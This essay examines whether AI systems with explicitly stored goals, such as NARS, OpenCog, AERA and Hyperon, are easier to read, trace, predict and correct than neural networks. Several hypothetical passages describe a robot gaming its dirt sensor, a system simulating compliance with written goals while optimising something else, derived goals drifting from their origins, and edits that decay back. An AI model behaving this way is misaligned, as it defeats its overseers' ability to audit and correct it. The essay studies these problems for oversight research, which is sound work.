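# Are AI systems with explicit goals easier to inspect than learned systems?

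## Explicit goals and what it means to inspect them

Some AI systems store their goals in memory as separate items that a person can look up and read. In others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, whatever functions as a goal is spread across a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training. Researchers who build systems with written goals often argue that people can audit and correct them in ways that are not possible with a trained network. Critics reply that the written goals determine less of the system's behaviour than they appear to, and some of the builders agree.

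### Named parts and trained weights

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, with memory, reasoning, learning and action as named parts. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, splits any system into an architecture (the mechanisms that stay the same over time) and variations (everything that may change). An agent's memories are its variations, and a cognitive architecture is the architecture of a mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of cognitive architectures at around three hundred, with at least a third of them active at the time.

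A learned system is a neural network whose trained numerical weights determine its behaviour. The network passes its input, such as a camera image, through layers of arithmetic in which the weights are multipliers. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output scores better on some measure. Nobody writes the weights by hand or labels them with what they do.

By Rosenbloom's distinction, a neural network also has an architecture, because its layers stay fixed while its weights change. Cognitive architectures learn too, but they store what changes mostly in named items, while neural networks store it in unnamed weights. Even this difference is not sharp. Kotseruba and Tsotsos divide cognitive architectures into symbolic designs, which apply explicit instructions to symbols; emergent designs, which work more like neural networks; and hybrids of the two. They found that most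 architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids.

### What a reader would find in one robot's memory

A household robot whose job is to keep a kitchen floor clean is locked out of the kitchen, and the key is on a desk in the hall. If the robot ran on a neural network alone, an engineer who inspected its memory would find arrays of weights, with no entry for floors, doors or keys. Four cognitive architectures would give the engineer something easier to read, though what they found would depend on the architecture.

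OpenCog, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, keeps its knowledge in a graph whose nodes and links are both called Atoms. The engineer would find a goal atom, a node that stands for "kitchen floor clean", with a number for its short-term importance, which governs how much attention the goal gets. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes links of the form "Context & Procedure → Goal", which here would lead to that node (when the floor is dirty, running the vacuuming procedure makes it clean). The system revises the truth-value on each link from experience. The goal rests on a basic drive, which is a piece of program that, for this robot, would measure dirt. Anyone who wants to know what "clean" means to the system has to read that program, not just the name of the node.

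In NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of the computer scientist Pei Wang, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true. OpenNARS's *ProceduralExamples* (2010), a set of worked cases for the open-source version, includes a robot at a door. The first line of input in that example is the goal `<{t001} --> [opened]>!`, roughly "make t001 opened", and the second is the belief that t001 is a door. An engineer inspecting the system would also see a desire-value on each event. Wang's *The self-organization of goals* defines the desire-value of a statement S as the truth-value of the statement "S is desired". Like every truth-value in NARS, it has a frequency (the share of the evidence that is positive) and a confidence (how much evidence there is). NARS calculates the desire-value from all the goals it has considered so far, and only events with a high desire-value become goals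 that it pursues.

In MicroPsi, which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach built on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, the engineer would see numbers. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) uses a common picture of needs in Psi theory, as leaking storage tanks that each have a current value and a target value. The robot's memory might hold an energy level of 0.3 against a target of 1, and a competence level of 0.8. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* lists, for each need, a target, the current deviation from it, a weight, a gain and a loss (how strongly good and bad events move the need), and a rate of decay. These drive levels don't refer to a kitchen. The robot acquires a goal, such as reaching the charging dock, by associating a need with the situations that have satisfied it.

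LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, uses feelings as motivation. In the design, the event "crumbs on the floor" would carry an unpleasant feeling, and vacuuming a pleasant one. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), this motivational system is part of LIDA's conceptual model but has not yet been implemented, so for now only the design can be inspected.

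### Explicit and implicit goals

An explicit goal is a goal stored as a separate item that the system's own processes read and use. A text file on the robot containing the words "I keep the kitchen clean" is not an explicit goal if no process reads it. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that motivation should exist as "inspectable control structure" and not only as text that the system can generate about itself. The paper observes that in most current conversational agents, any motivation is implicit in the prompt or in fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main training run.

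An implicit goal is a result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not it appears anywhere in the system. The lecture notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* give the example of a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares, A and B, under three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; if at A, move to B; if at B, move to A. Both squares end up clean, but none of the rules mentions a clean floor as something to achieve, so the machine has an implicit goal and no explicit one.

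Goertzel (2010), in *Goals and Meta-Goals*, defines implicit goals as the functions that a system seems, to an outside observer, to be trying to maximise. His "explicit" goals are the ones a system models itself as pursuing, which is close to, but not the same as, a stored item. Because any series of actions maximises something, he tests whether an implicit goal gives a simple and natural account of the behaviour. The two-square cleaner also runs its battery down every day, but the goal of emptying its battery does not explain why it sucks only where there is dirt.

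Suppose the kitchen robot has a goal atom, "kitchen floor clean", and a drive program that reads a dirt sensor under the front bumper. Suppose it then learns that nudging crumbs under the refrigerator lowers the sensor reading faster than vacuuming does. The goal atom has not changed, and the robot's processes still read and use it, but the robot now gets the floor clean only where the sensor passes. This can happen without any tampering, and an engineer who read only the goal would find nothing wrong.

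Goertzel uses himself as an example. At his startup Webmind in the late 1990s, he believed he was giving equal weight to making money and building advanced AI, but in hindsight his actions looked more like 30% money and 70% AI. He calls a goal system "well-aligned" when its explicit goals reflect its implicit ones fairly accurately, and thinks this usually takes long practice. He and his colleagues don't expect the difference between explicit and implicit goals to disappear in machines. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a redesigned successor to OpenCog that is meant to pursue both goals it represents explicitly and goals that arise from its self-organising dynamics. Mikeda and Goertzel warn that a system could learn to simulate compliance with its written goals while optimising something else. They propose keeping auditable records at several levels, from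 motivational states to individual actions, though this helps only if the other objective shows up in at least one of those records.

### Reading, tracing, predicting, correcting

People use "inspection" for at least four tasks: reading a goal, tracing an action back to its causes, predicting behaviour, and correcting it. The OpenNARS door example shows how one of these tasks can be possible without another.

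The nine lines of input here are easy to read, though it takes two of them to understand "t001", which means nothing until another entry identifies it as a door. The Hyperon team has tested a distributed version of its graph with 300 million Atoms. At that size, each item may be just as legible, but finding all the items relevant to a given goal becomes a search problem.

A trace is the recorded chain of steps that led from goals and beliefs to an action. The OpenNARS robot goes to the desk, picks up the key, goes to the door and opens it. The reasoning works backwards from opening the door, which requires holding the key and being at the door. To hold the key, the robot must be able to reach it, and the key is on the desk, so the robot drives there first. Someone who wonders why it set off away from the kitchen can get a complete answer from the trace, at least as far as the logic goes.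 The examples deliberately leave out control, which is how the system picks the goals and beliefs to work on at each moment.

Another OpenNARS case shows that predicting a system's behavior takes more than knowing its goal. The goal is the same, but the robot can also go to the door and break it. The system prefers this path because it is simpler and so has a higher confidence. Once the system derives that the door will end up broken, which violates a second goal, it holds back unless another motive is strong enough. Suppose an engineer reads the goal and correctly traces the robot's trip to the desk, and the robot then acquires a belief about breaking doors. The engineer predicts another trip to the desk, but the robot goes straight for the door. To predict this correctly, the engineer would have needed to know the new belief, the competing goals and their strengths, and have some idea of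 which of these the system would process before it acted.

If the owner then wants to correct the robot, they can delete the belief about breaking doors in a single edit, but the robot could learn it again, because NARS also forms hypotheses from sequences of events it observes. Adding a goal that doors stay whole works only as long as nothing outweighs it. Removing the original goal may not be enough either. NARS makes derived goals from an earlier goal and a belief about how to reach it, and it processes each derived goal independently of the goal it came from, so a robot that no longer has to clean the kitchen might still fetch the key.

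Success at a later task does not require success at the earlier ones either. A family that has lived with the robot for a year may predict its rounds quite well without having read any of its memory. A technician can retrain a neural network out of a bad habit without tracing where the habit came from. "Easier to inspect" is therefore at least four claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

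### Unequal systems

The cognitive architectures in this dispute are research prototypes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that an architecture differs from the agents people build with it, which often show only some of the abilities claimed in the theory. Readers often cannot tell from the publications whether an ability comes from the architecture or from custom work for one demonstration.

The individual cases support this to varying degrees. NARS does run, and *Operations and Goals* (Wang, Hammer and Johansson, 2022) reports that people are using it to control robots and virtual characters. In one of its public code repositories, OpenCog describes its language pipeline as "crude" and its motivation module, OpenPsi, as a mashup of two unrelated ideas. Bach's model of motivation, as he described it in 2012, was limited to simple simulations with several agents. Mikeda and Goertzel present their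 2026 design as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system.

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. In 2023, the Hyperon team admitted that it was unfair to compare the language models of the time with Hyperon's hypothesised future abilities, but argued that language models could not overcome their shortcomings without radical changes to their design. They gave examples of problems from university physics and elementary number theory that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could not solve. Neural networks can now solve harder problems than these.

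This gap makes direct comparison difficult. A person can follow the OpenNARS door example from goal to action partly because NARS writes its goals down, and partly because the example has only nine lines. A tiny neural network that steered the two-square vacuum cleaner would also be fairly easy to understand. Nobody has built a system with written goals that matches a 2026 language model, so nobody knows what reading such a system's memory would be like. The question is therefore partly about designs and how legible they would be if they grew. It is also about working systems, which differ so much in ability that size alone may explain a difference in how easily people can inspect them.

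## The designers' case that explicit goals can be read, traced and edited

A machine that runs on hand-written rules gives people little reason to ask for explanations, because its programmers know what they put into it. A machine that learns for itself is different, as Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, points out, because its designers don't know most of what it has learned. Kristinn Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University develops AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which builds small models of cause and effect from experience. He and other designers hold that a system can learn in this way and stay open to inspection, provided it keeps its goals as explicit items and reasons from them to its actions. Their argument has four steps:

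1. The goals sit in known places, such as OpenCog's goal atoms, so an auditor has somewhere definite to look.
2. The system chooses its actions by inference that cites those goals.
3. The inference leaves a trace. If someone asks why an agent made a remark, Mikeda and Goertzel want the answer to lead back to a motivational state and a choice of action, and not get "lost in the fog of token probabilities".
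4. A person can change a goal and see the effect. Thórisson argues that only explicit goals can be compared with one another, "systematically modified", put on hold or deliberately abandoned.

Thórisson's last step is about what an information system can do with its goals. A person can do the same only if they know which item to change and the rest of the system responds to the change.

### OpenCog's rule for choosing actions

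Each of OpenCog's "Context & Procedure → Goal" links has a truth-value that estimates how likely the procedure is to achieve the goal in that context. In the kitchen robot's memory, the link from "floor dirty" and "run the vacuum" to "kitchen floor clean" might have a strength of 0.9, while the link from "floor dirty" and "sweep" to the same goal might have a strength of 0.6. The robot would then vacuum, and an engineer who wants to know why it didn't sweep could compare the two numbers.

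Because context, procedure and goal are separate items, the system can hold any two fixed and search for the third. To decide what to do, it searches for a procedure that fits the goal and the present context. It can also search for contexts in which a given procedure achieves the goal, and find that vacuuming works well on tiles and badly on a rug. Where the robot has little experience, it can use reasoning to estimate how well a procedure will work. If it has never vacuumed the hall, for example, it can infer a value from what happened in the kitchen. Mikeda and Goertzel keep part of this approach in their 2026 design for conversational agents. A reasoning system called Probabilistic Logic Networks generates some of the candidate actions by chaining backwards from goals, and the others come from stored schemas, memory and a language model.

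The designers' case looks strongest when the robot has learned something bad. If it has learned to nudge crumbs under the refrigerator, its memory holds a link with a high strength from "floor dirty" and "nudge crumbs" to "kitchen floor clean". The goal atom doesn't show this behavior, but an engineer who lists every link that leads into the goal, sorted by strength, will find this one near the top, possibly before the robot has nudged crumbs often enough for anyone to notice.

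This depends on the engineer recognising the procedure. If the robot built it from motor commands and labelled it with a serial number, the engineer would see a strong link from something unintelligible to something familiar, and would have to run the procedure or read its code to find out what it does. The argument also assumes that everything the robot does goes through such links, but Goertzel concedes that goals only give a system like this a direction.

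### AERA moves a sphere

The most detailed worked trace comes from a master's thesis, *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), which follows AERA through a simulated task. AERA controls a robotic arm that is holding a cube at the start, and its goal is to bring a sphere to a certain position. Its three commands are move, grab and release.

AERA keeps what it has learned in a large number of very small models, each with a left-hand side and a right-hand side. When the current situation matches the left side, the model predicts the right side. AERA can also use the model in the other direction: if it observes the right side, it puts forward the left side as a possible cause, and if it wants the right side, the left side becomes a way to get it. Three models matter for picking things up:

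- If the hand receives the command to grab an object, the hand will then be attached to that object.
- The grabbing model applies when the hand is empty and is at the same position as an object that is not a hand.
- If the hand receives the command to release, it will then be attached to nothing.

AERA starts from the goal that sphere *s* is at position 15. Chaining backwards, it derives the subgoal that hand *h* is at position 0, and from that the command to move the hand by −25, which implies that the hand was at 25 and the sphere at 0. Someone watching would see the hand pass position 15, where the sphere is meant to go, and might think the system had made a mistake. The trace shows that the hand went to 0 to reach the sphere, which it had to do before it could bring the sphere to 15. AERA repeats this process in every time frame, simulating several branches and committing to the most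 promising.

A companion program, the AERA Visualizer, displays all this. A user who selects the prediction that the hand will be empty can see the model that produced it and the release command that triggered the model. Rörbeck calls such explanations shallow because each covers only one step, but the user can follow them one by one back to the goal.

The records are harder to read than this retelling suggests. In AERA's models, variables such as *v0* and *v3* stand for things, and *v0* is the hand in one stored pattern and the object to be grabbed in another. A third pattern links these two by matching their variables. Rörbeck needed several diagrams and a page of prose to explain how the system represents a hand touching something. A person can learn to read this, as people learn to read code, but someone with no training could not audit it.

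Rörbeck cites an earlier demonstration of a harder task than the arm, in which AERA learned to take part in a simulated television interview by observing two people in conversation. The published trace, however, is for the arm task, which has one goal, a few objects and three commands.

### Rörbeck's comparison

The arm task was part of a larger inquiry into whether any existing cognitive architecture could explain itself. Rörbeck distinguishes interpretable systems, which people can make sense of afterwards with enough work, from explainable ones, which can produce valid explanations themselves. By this standard, a neural network is at best interpretable. For Rörbeck, an explanation must be testable and must name causes without which the outcome would have been different. If the explanation for a closed door is that it was locked, someone can test that by unlocking it and trying again.

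Rörbeck derives four requirements from this. The system must be able to process causal knowledge. It must be able to inspect, evaluate and modify what it knows, because an explanation built on an outdated model will be wrong. It must attach a confidence to everything it learns, since "likely" could mean 51% or 99%. And it must be able to draw new conclusions from its knowledge and current input.

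Soar is a long-established architecture built around if-then rules, and Rörbeck thinks it would be easy to link a Soar agent's action to the rule behind it. An add-on called Debrief already stored agents' states during a simulation, answered a user's questions afterwards, and found causes by rerunning the simulation with some states changed. But Soar also uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences among actions based on how well they turn out. An engineer can read that the agent prefers the left-hand corridor with a value of 0.7, though reinforcement learning leaves little to explain how the agent arrived at that value. Rörbeck concludes that this puts a hard limit on how deep explanations in Soar can go.

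The same difficulty could arise in other designs with written goals. Mikeda and Goertzel's agent becomes more likely to take an action in a given kind of situation whenever the action serves its needs. After a few hundred conversations, it might often suggest breathing exercises because a number has gradually risen. The auditable records Mikeda and Goertzel propose could preserve the history behind that number if the system kept them long enough. Without that history, a named item with a learned number is only somewhat more informative than an unnamed weight.

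Rörbeck rules out LIDA because it is complex and does not focus on reflectivity, a system's ability to examine its own knowledge. LIDA interprets what it perceives to decide what to do next, but Rörbeck thinks it may not capture why events happen. This verdict matters less for an outside auditor than it seems to, because a person could read LIDA's memory even if LIDA itself could not.

NARS meets the requirements, and Rörbeck calls it a great candidate, but with a restriction. A user can ask NARS questions in its own language, but not every correct answer is about causes. For example, if a user enters that gulls are swimmers and asks NARS to name a swimmer, it will answer with the gull. A causal answer requires a stored statement about successive events, in the form "E1 is followed by E2". The user can then ask what comes before E2. NARS counts each time E2 follows E1 as evidence for the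 statement, and each time E1 occurs alone as evidence against it.

One event can regularly precede another without causing it. A NARS robot in a farmyard might learn that the rooster crows before sunrise and, if asked why the sun rose, cite the crowing. Rörbeck allows for this by saying that the earlier event explains the later one only if it really is the cause. AERA comes out best because its models are causal by design and separate a cause, such as the match that starts a forest fire, from the conditions it needs, such as oxygen. Yet AERA also infers causes from observed patterns, and these inferences may be wrong.

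A robot's false belief can still correctly explain its action to an auditor. If a robot shuts the rooster in a shed because it believes that this will delay the dawn, that belief is the true reason for the action, and an engineer would want to find it recorded. Rörbeck's restriction on NARS limits how well the system can explain the world. It limits the ability to trace an action much less, because tracing needs only a faithful record of the inferences that the system used. NARS provided such a record in the case of the locked door.

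The comparison has clear weaknesses as evidence. Thórisson supervised the thesis, and the co-advisors were Pei Wang, who designed NARS, and Patrick Hammer, who has also worked on it. The two architectures that did best are the advisors' own. The title page lists no examiner. Rörbeck did not score the four systems on the four requirements, and dismissed Soar and LIDA after what the thesis describes as a shallower look. A passage on why NARS's backward inference falls short of causal explanation still contains a note to add an example. There were no human subjects, so nobody measured whether a reader with the Visualizer could answer questions about the arm correctly, or how long it took them. Rörbeck finds it "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if given a goal to do so, but the arm did not do this, and a person read its records instead.

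Part of the contrast with neural networks is also out of date. Rörbeck wrote in 2022 that neural networks do not learn complex tasks with many steps. By 2026, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* was describing coding agents that help to build the next generation of coding agents. This progress does not affect the claim that neural networks are hard to explain, but it removes an argument that little would be lost by doing without them.

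### Explanations that the system needs for itself

Engineers often add logging to a system and later switch it off to save time or memory, but Thórisson has a reason to think this would not happen to the traces in a system like AERA. According to his explanation hypothesis, a machine that learns about many kinds of things without a teacher has to generate explanations in order to learn at all. When a plan fails, the system has to identify which of its beliefs was responsible, which requires explicit access to its beliefs, its goals and the steps that led to the plan. If he is right, the system needs the trace to learn, and an auditor can read that same trace.

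He offers this as a hypothesis supported by arguments, not experiments. It implies that nobody will achieve general machine intelligence without explicit representations of causal relations. This implication is harder to defend because neural networks have become much more general since 2021 without a separate store of causal models. Their progress does not affect the narrower claim that a system like AERA would need its own traces.

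Thórisson later developed the idea with Rörbeck and others into an account of explanation driven by explicit goals. Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024), in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, build on it with a method that would make a trace show more than the path the system took. While the system chains backwards from a goal, it also searches its knowledge for anything that would block the plan (an "attack"). It then looks for a way to defeat each attack. A plan counts as an explanation once the system has defeated every attack on it.

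Their example is an agent that has to avoid becoming thirsty. It plans to walk along a path to a water hole. On the way it notices a dark shape on the ground and remembers seeing a snake nearby. A snake on the path would block the plan, so the agent throws a stone at the shape to see whether it moves. If asked why it threw the stone, the agent could reply that it was testing whether the shape was a snake, and that if it wasn't, it could keep walking to the water.

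People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why someone did one thing and not another, according to research in psychology and the social sciences reviewed by Rörbeck. The robot arm's trace does little to answer that question, because it shows only the steps from the goal to the chosen command. A graph of attacks and answers would also show the objections the system considered and how it handled them.

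Eberding and colleagues wrote the answers about the stone to illustrate the method. They had adapted software for drawing argument graphs to AERA's syntax but were still integrating the method. They acknowledge that AERA did not yet handle several conflicting goals or competing ways to achieve one, which a household robot would face every day. They also define an explanation without reference to who receives it, because its purpose is to help the system plan. An argument graph with hundreds of attacks and answers might therefore help AERA plan but be of no use to its owner.

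### Changing a goal and watching what happens

There is less evidence for editing than for reading or tracing. Rörbeck's demonstration does not include an edit, but we can work out what would happen if an engineer changed the goal from position 15 to position 20 before the arm moved. AERA would still have to fetch the sphere from position 0, so its next command would still be to move the hand by −25. The edit would make no visible difference until the arm was carrying the sphere, so an engineer who watched only the next action could wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

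Mikeda and Goertzel's design permits a more exact analysis, because they publish the formula by which their agent scores a candidate action *a* when it has time to deliberate:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, the $C_{ij}$ are considerations in favour of the action under that goal, $p_i$ is the number of such considerations, and the $D_{ik}$ are objections to it. One example agent, CompanionAgent, guides people through meditation, and its goals include nurturing and clarity. In an illustration with invented numbers, nurturing has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each action has one consideration under each goal and no objections. Empathising rates 0.8 for nurturing and 0.3 for clarity, so it scores 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Challenging the student's belief rates 0.3 and 0.9, so it scores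 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54, and the agent empathises. If an engineer swaps the two weights, the scores become 0.50 and 0.66, and the agent challenges the belief. The engineer can calculate this change in advance, whereas the effect of adjusting a weight in a large neural network is much harder to predict.

Reading the formula can also reveal a problem before anyone builds the agent. Mikeda and Goertzel say that the last factor gives strong objections, especially those about safety or legitimacy, a "veto-like force". But each objection reduces only one goal's contribution to the sum. If an action meets a total objection under legitimacy and none under the other goals, it loses the points for legitimacy but can still win on the rest. For a true veto, the objection would have to count under every goal.

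In urgent situations the agent relies less on this score and more on a fast path that responds to its most pressing need, so the same edit would have less effect on a student in crisis. There is also a subtler obstacle to editing. The design takes its outer control from a framework called MetaMo, which treats the agent's goals and its modulators (settings such as arousal and focus) as a single state. MetaMo requires the function *F* that updates this state to satisfy

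$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x, y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states. The purpose is to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour. An engineer's edit to the state is also a disturbance. Take two copies of the agent in the same conversation, and shift the goals of one by a distance of 0.4. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the copies can be at most 0.21 apart after one cycle and 0.115 after two, and the limit keeps falling towards 0.02. The edited agent would not do anything wild, but within a few turns it would have drifted most of the way back to where it would have been anyway. To make a correction last, the engineer would have to change the update rule itself, for example the weights or target levels inside it. How far this applies to the finished agent is uncertain, since Mikeda and Goertzel have not completed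 the mathematical connection between their scoring rule and MetaMo's guarantee.

Goertzel says Hyperon's goal system is designed to preserve goals while the system repeatedly modifies itself. This would help auditors, because a goal they read in March would still be there in June. But the system must also distinguish authorised corrections from drift, or better goal preservation will make its goals harder to fix.

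### What the Hyperon project promises

Hyperon's developers now present auditability as a selling point. In the 2026 post *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel argues that regulators are converging on demands for "auditable reasoning", and that governments and regulated industries want systems they can "verify rather than trust". He says almost no such systems are available. His requirements for the next generation of AI include a memory that records where its contents came from and reasoning that can "inspect its own intermediate steps". He names Hyperon's knowledge graph and logic engine among the ingredients that he and his colleagues have built. The post aims to recruit executives, researchers and investors for his new organisation, and it reports no test in which anyone audited anything with these tools.

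Mindplex's *ELI5*, an introduction to Hyperon for beginners, describes it as an operating system for cognition that handles goals alongside concepts and facts, and that makes extensive use of language models "without putting them in charge". SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel founded to develop decentralised AI, promised reproducible runs and "safer, more transparent applications" when it announced Hyperon's first alpha version. In an interview with DL News, a representative of the project said that an associated language, MeTTa-IL, should make a program's behaviour unambiguous enough to verify before deployment. Most of these promises are too general to check, but reproducible runs would help with tracing, because an engineer could replay a strange decision with one belief removed, much as Debrief did for Soar.

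The designers also use "auditable" to mean several things. In Goertzel's post, buyers worry about control, because a board decision or an acquisition could redirect a system they depend on. Open source code lets outsiders read the program, but a learning system's behaviour also depends on what it has learned, and Goertzel calls neural networks with published weights black boxes. Only the claim that a system's reasoning can be audited bears on whether explicit goals make it easier to inspect, and so far the public has little to test that claim on. The most accessible product is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as running on ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon's memory and reasoning on top.

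A commenter on the OpenBGI post thought that neural networks were already doing some of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes out its thinking as a program or script, runs it, looks at the result and revises it. A person can read all of these files, which record the steps of the work, but none of them is a stored goal that an engineer could edit to redirect the agent.

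## Why derived goals and learned rules can depart from the written goals

Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel both design systems that store goals as readable items, but they argue that those goals don't fully determine what the systems will do. Wang's reason is that NARS derives further goals from the ones it has, and Goertzel's is that OpenCog learns how to judge whether it is achieving its goals. If they are right, an engineer could read every goal that people gave such a system and still be wrong about what it is pursuing.

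### How NARS gets from one goal to the next

When NARS works backwards from a goal, each step it finds is a candidate for a new goal. Wang (2012), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, shows how to calculate a desire-value for each candidate, which is how strongly the system should desire it. The desire-value of S is based on the statement "S is desired", which Wang defines as "S implies D", where D stands for everything the system currently desires. D never appears in the system's memory. Wang introduces it so that NARS can calculate desire-values with the rules it already has for beliefs.

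Suppose the robot that is locked out of the kitchen wants the floor clean, and believes that being in the kitchen leads to a clean floor. A clean floor implies D, so being in the kitchen also implies D, though less surely. NARS gets the new value from its rule for deduction. If the goal has frequency $f_1$ and confidence $c_1$, and the belief has $f_2$ and $c_2$, the derived goal has

$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$$

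The table below applies this three times. The original goal starts at (1.0, 0.9), the same values NARS gives by default to a judgment a user enters without numbers. Each belief used has the value (0.9, 0.9). The last column combines frequency $f$ and confidence $c$ into an expected desirability, $d = c(f - 0.5) + 0.5$, where 0.5 means the system has no preference.

| Goal | Frequency | Confidence | Expected desirability |
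|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen floor clean (original) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Robot in the kitchen | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Key in the gripper | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Robot at the desk | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Frequency falls by a tenth at each step. Confidence falls faster because the rule multiplies the two confidences together and then by both frequencies. In Wang's measure of evidence, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to nine observations, and 0.35 to about half of one. Some NARS code uses other functions for desires that make confidence fall more slowly, but a long chain still ends in a weak goal.

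A derived goal first adjusts the desire-value of its event, because a system that acted on it straight away might ruin a more important goal. NARS then pursues the event only if

$$p(d - 0.5) > t$$

where $p$ is the expected plausibility (how sure the system is that it has a way to bring the event about) and $t$ is a threshold that Wang describes as a measure of the system's caution. Take a plausibility of 0.8 throughout and a threshold of 0.1, both invented for illustration. Being in the kitchen scores 0.23 and holding the key scores 0.13, so the robot pursues both. Being at the desk scores only 0.06, so the robot stays where it is, although it can't get the key without going there.

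More support could lead the robot to act. It might also have to dust the desk and collect the post on it, and separate chains of reasoning from these two goals might each give "robot at the desk" the same value of (0.73, 0.35). NARS merges values that rest on separate evidence by adding up the evidence. With two of the three goals, the score rises to 0.095, which is still too low. With all three, confidence reaches 0.62 and the score is 0.11, so the robot sets off.

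It would be hard to say which goal the robot is now serving, because each of the three contributed a third of the evidence and none was enough alone. Removing either the kitchen goal or the dusting goal, along with the evidence that came from it, would stop the trip. The phrase "the parent goal" is convenient for a single chain but doesn't fit when several chains meet.

### Why a derived goal can outlive its parent

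A derived goal in NARS can outlast its parent because the system processes the two independently, whereas a subroutine in ordinary software runs only as part of the program that called it. Wang explains in *The self-organization of goals* that a system with limited time and memory can't remember every derivation and consult it whenever a goal comes up. Dropping a derived goal along with its parent would also sometimes be a mistake, because the derived goal may still be worth pursuing. If the owner mops the floor herself, the robot doesn't need the key today, but it may need it tomorrow, and another goal may have come to depend on the key.

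Wang takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of human motives, in which something people first do as a means becomes an end. Wang's own term, "goal alienation", refers to a derived goal that the system pursues for its own sake and that no longer serves the goal it came from, or even blocks it. For example, a robot with only one gripper can't pick up a broom if holding a key has become a goal in itself.

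The original goals may also disappear. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022) mention in a footnote in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* that goals in NARS may be temporary, so users could enter the original goals again from time to time. An auditor who finds a goal in the input file therefore cannot assume that the system still has it.

### How much of its ancestry a goal carries

NARS does keep some history of each item, in an evidence record that lists the serial numbers of the inputs the item came from. The record of a derived item combines the records of the two items that produced it. If the kitchen goal was input 1 and the three beliefs were inputs 2, 3 and 4, the record for "robot at the desk" would contain all four numbers, and an engineer with a log of the inputs could look up each one.

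NARS keeps this record to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Before merging two values, it checks whether their records overlap. This check requires only a list of inputs, not an account of how they led to the result. A short run in Wang's course notes, *Inference Rules*, shows the difference. The user enters three conflicting statements: *a* is a kind of *b*, *b* is a kind of *c*, and *a* is not a kind of *c*. After some inference, NARS has revised all three. The frequency of the first has dropped from 1.00 to 0.86, and the frequency of the second from 1.00 to 0.47. Each revised statement now has a record containing the numbers 1, 2 and 3, in varying order. The engineer can see that every input contributed to every result, but the records don't identify the inferences, which were different in each case.

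The record also has a maximum length, because NARS has to complete each step of inference in roughly constant time. Wang leaves the limit as a system setting, and programmers have chosen very different values. Hahm (2020) set it at 30 entries in *NARS Python*, while a Prolog version on the SWI-Prolog website allows 20,000. *narust-158*, a Rust reimplementation of an older OpenNARS, interleaves the two parents' records and drops any entries past the limit. In its tests, merging a record of input 4 with a record of inputs 1, 3 and 2 gives the list 1, 4, 3, 2. With a limit of three entries, input 2 is lost, and with a limit of one, only input 1 remains.

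Wang argues that little goes wrong, because NARS forgets only distant ancestors and so rarely counts evidence twice by mistake. That is a reasonable defence of the record as a check on double counting, but an auditor often wants to see the distant ancestors. The engineer wants to know whether anything a person asked for led the robot to the desk. If the original goal is the entry that was cut, the record will still list some beliefs about keys and doors but won't mention a clean floor.

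The limits Wang describes apply to what NARS can remember and use while it is working, so the people who run it could still copy every derivation to a disk that the system never consults. NARS would still treat its derived goals as independent, and alienation would still happen, but an engineer could trace an alienated goal back to its origin by searching the log, which would be very large.

### Whether a designer could forbid goal alienation

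Wang considers letting the system derive only goals that it can prove to be consistent with the original ones. He accepts that this is possible, but says the system would then be like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. Deriving goals relies on beliefs, which summarise past experience and so may mislead. A system that waited for proof would hardly ever act on what it had learned. He concludes that to ban goal alienation "means to ban intelligence". He adds that goal alienation is also responsible for much of what people admire in themselves. They enjoy music and games whatever purpose these once served, and many high achievers love the work more than the rewards.

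Wang's conclusion depends on his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that derives only provably safe goals fails this definition almost automatically. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems could accept everything Wang says about NARS and still ask how much of that ability a system would lose if it were banned from deriving goals not proven safe.

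This disagreement came up in a dialogue published in 2012 between Wang and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Wang did not think a carefully designed goal system could make a general AI safe. He argued that a general AI has to be adaptive, so the goals it actively pursues will keep changing with experience, and its initial goals will not fully restrict them. One reader complained that Wang, unlike Muehlhauser, did not distinguish instrumental goals from ultimate ones.

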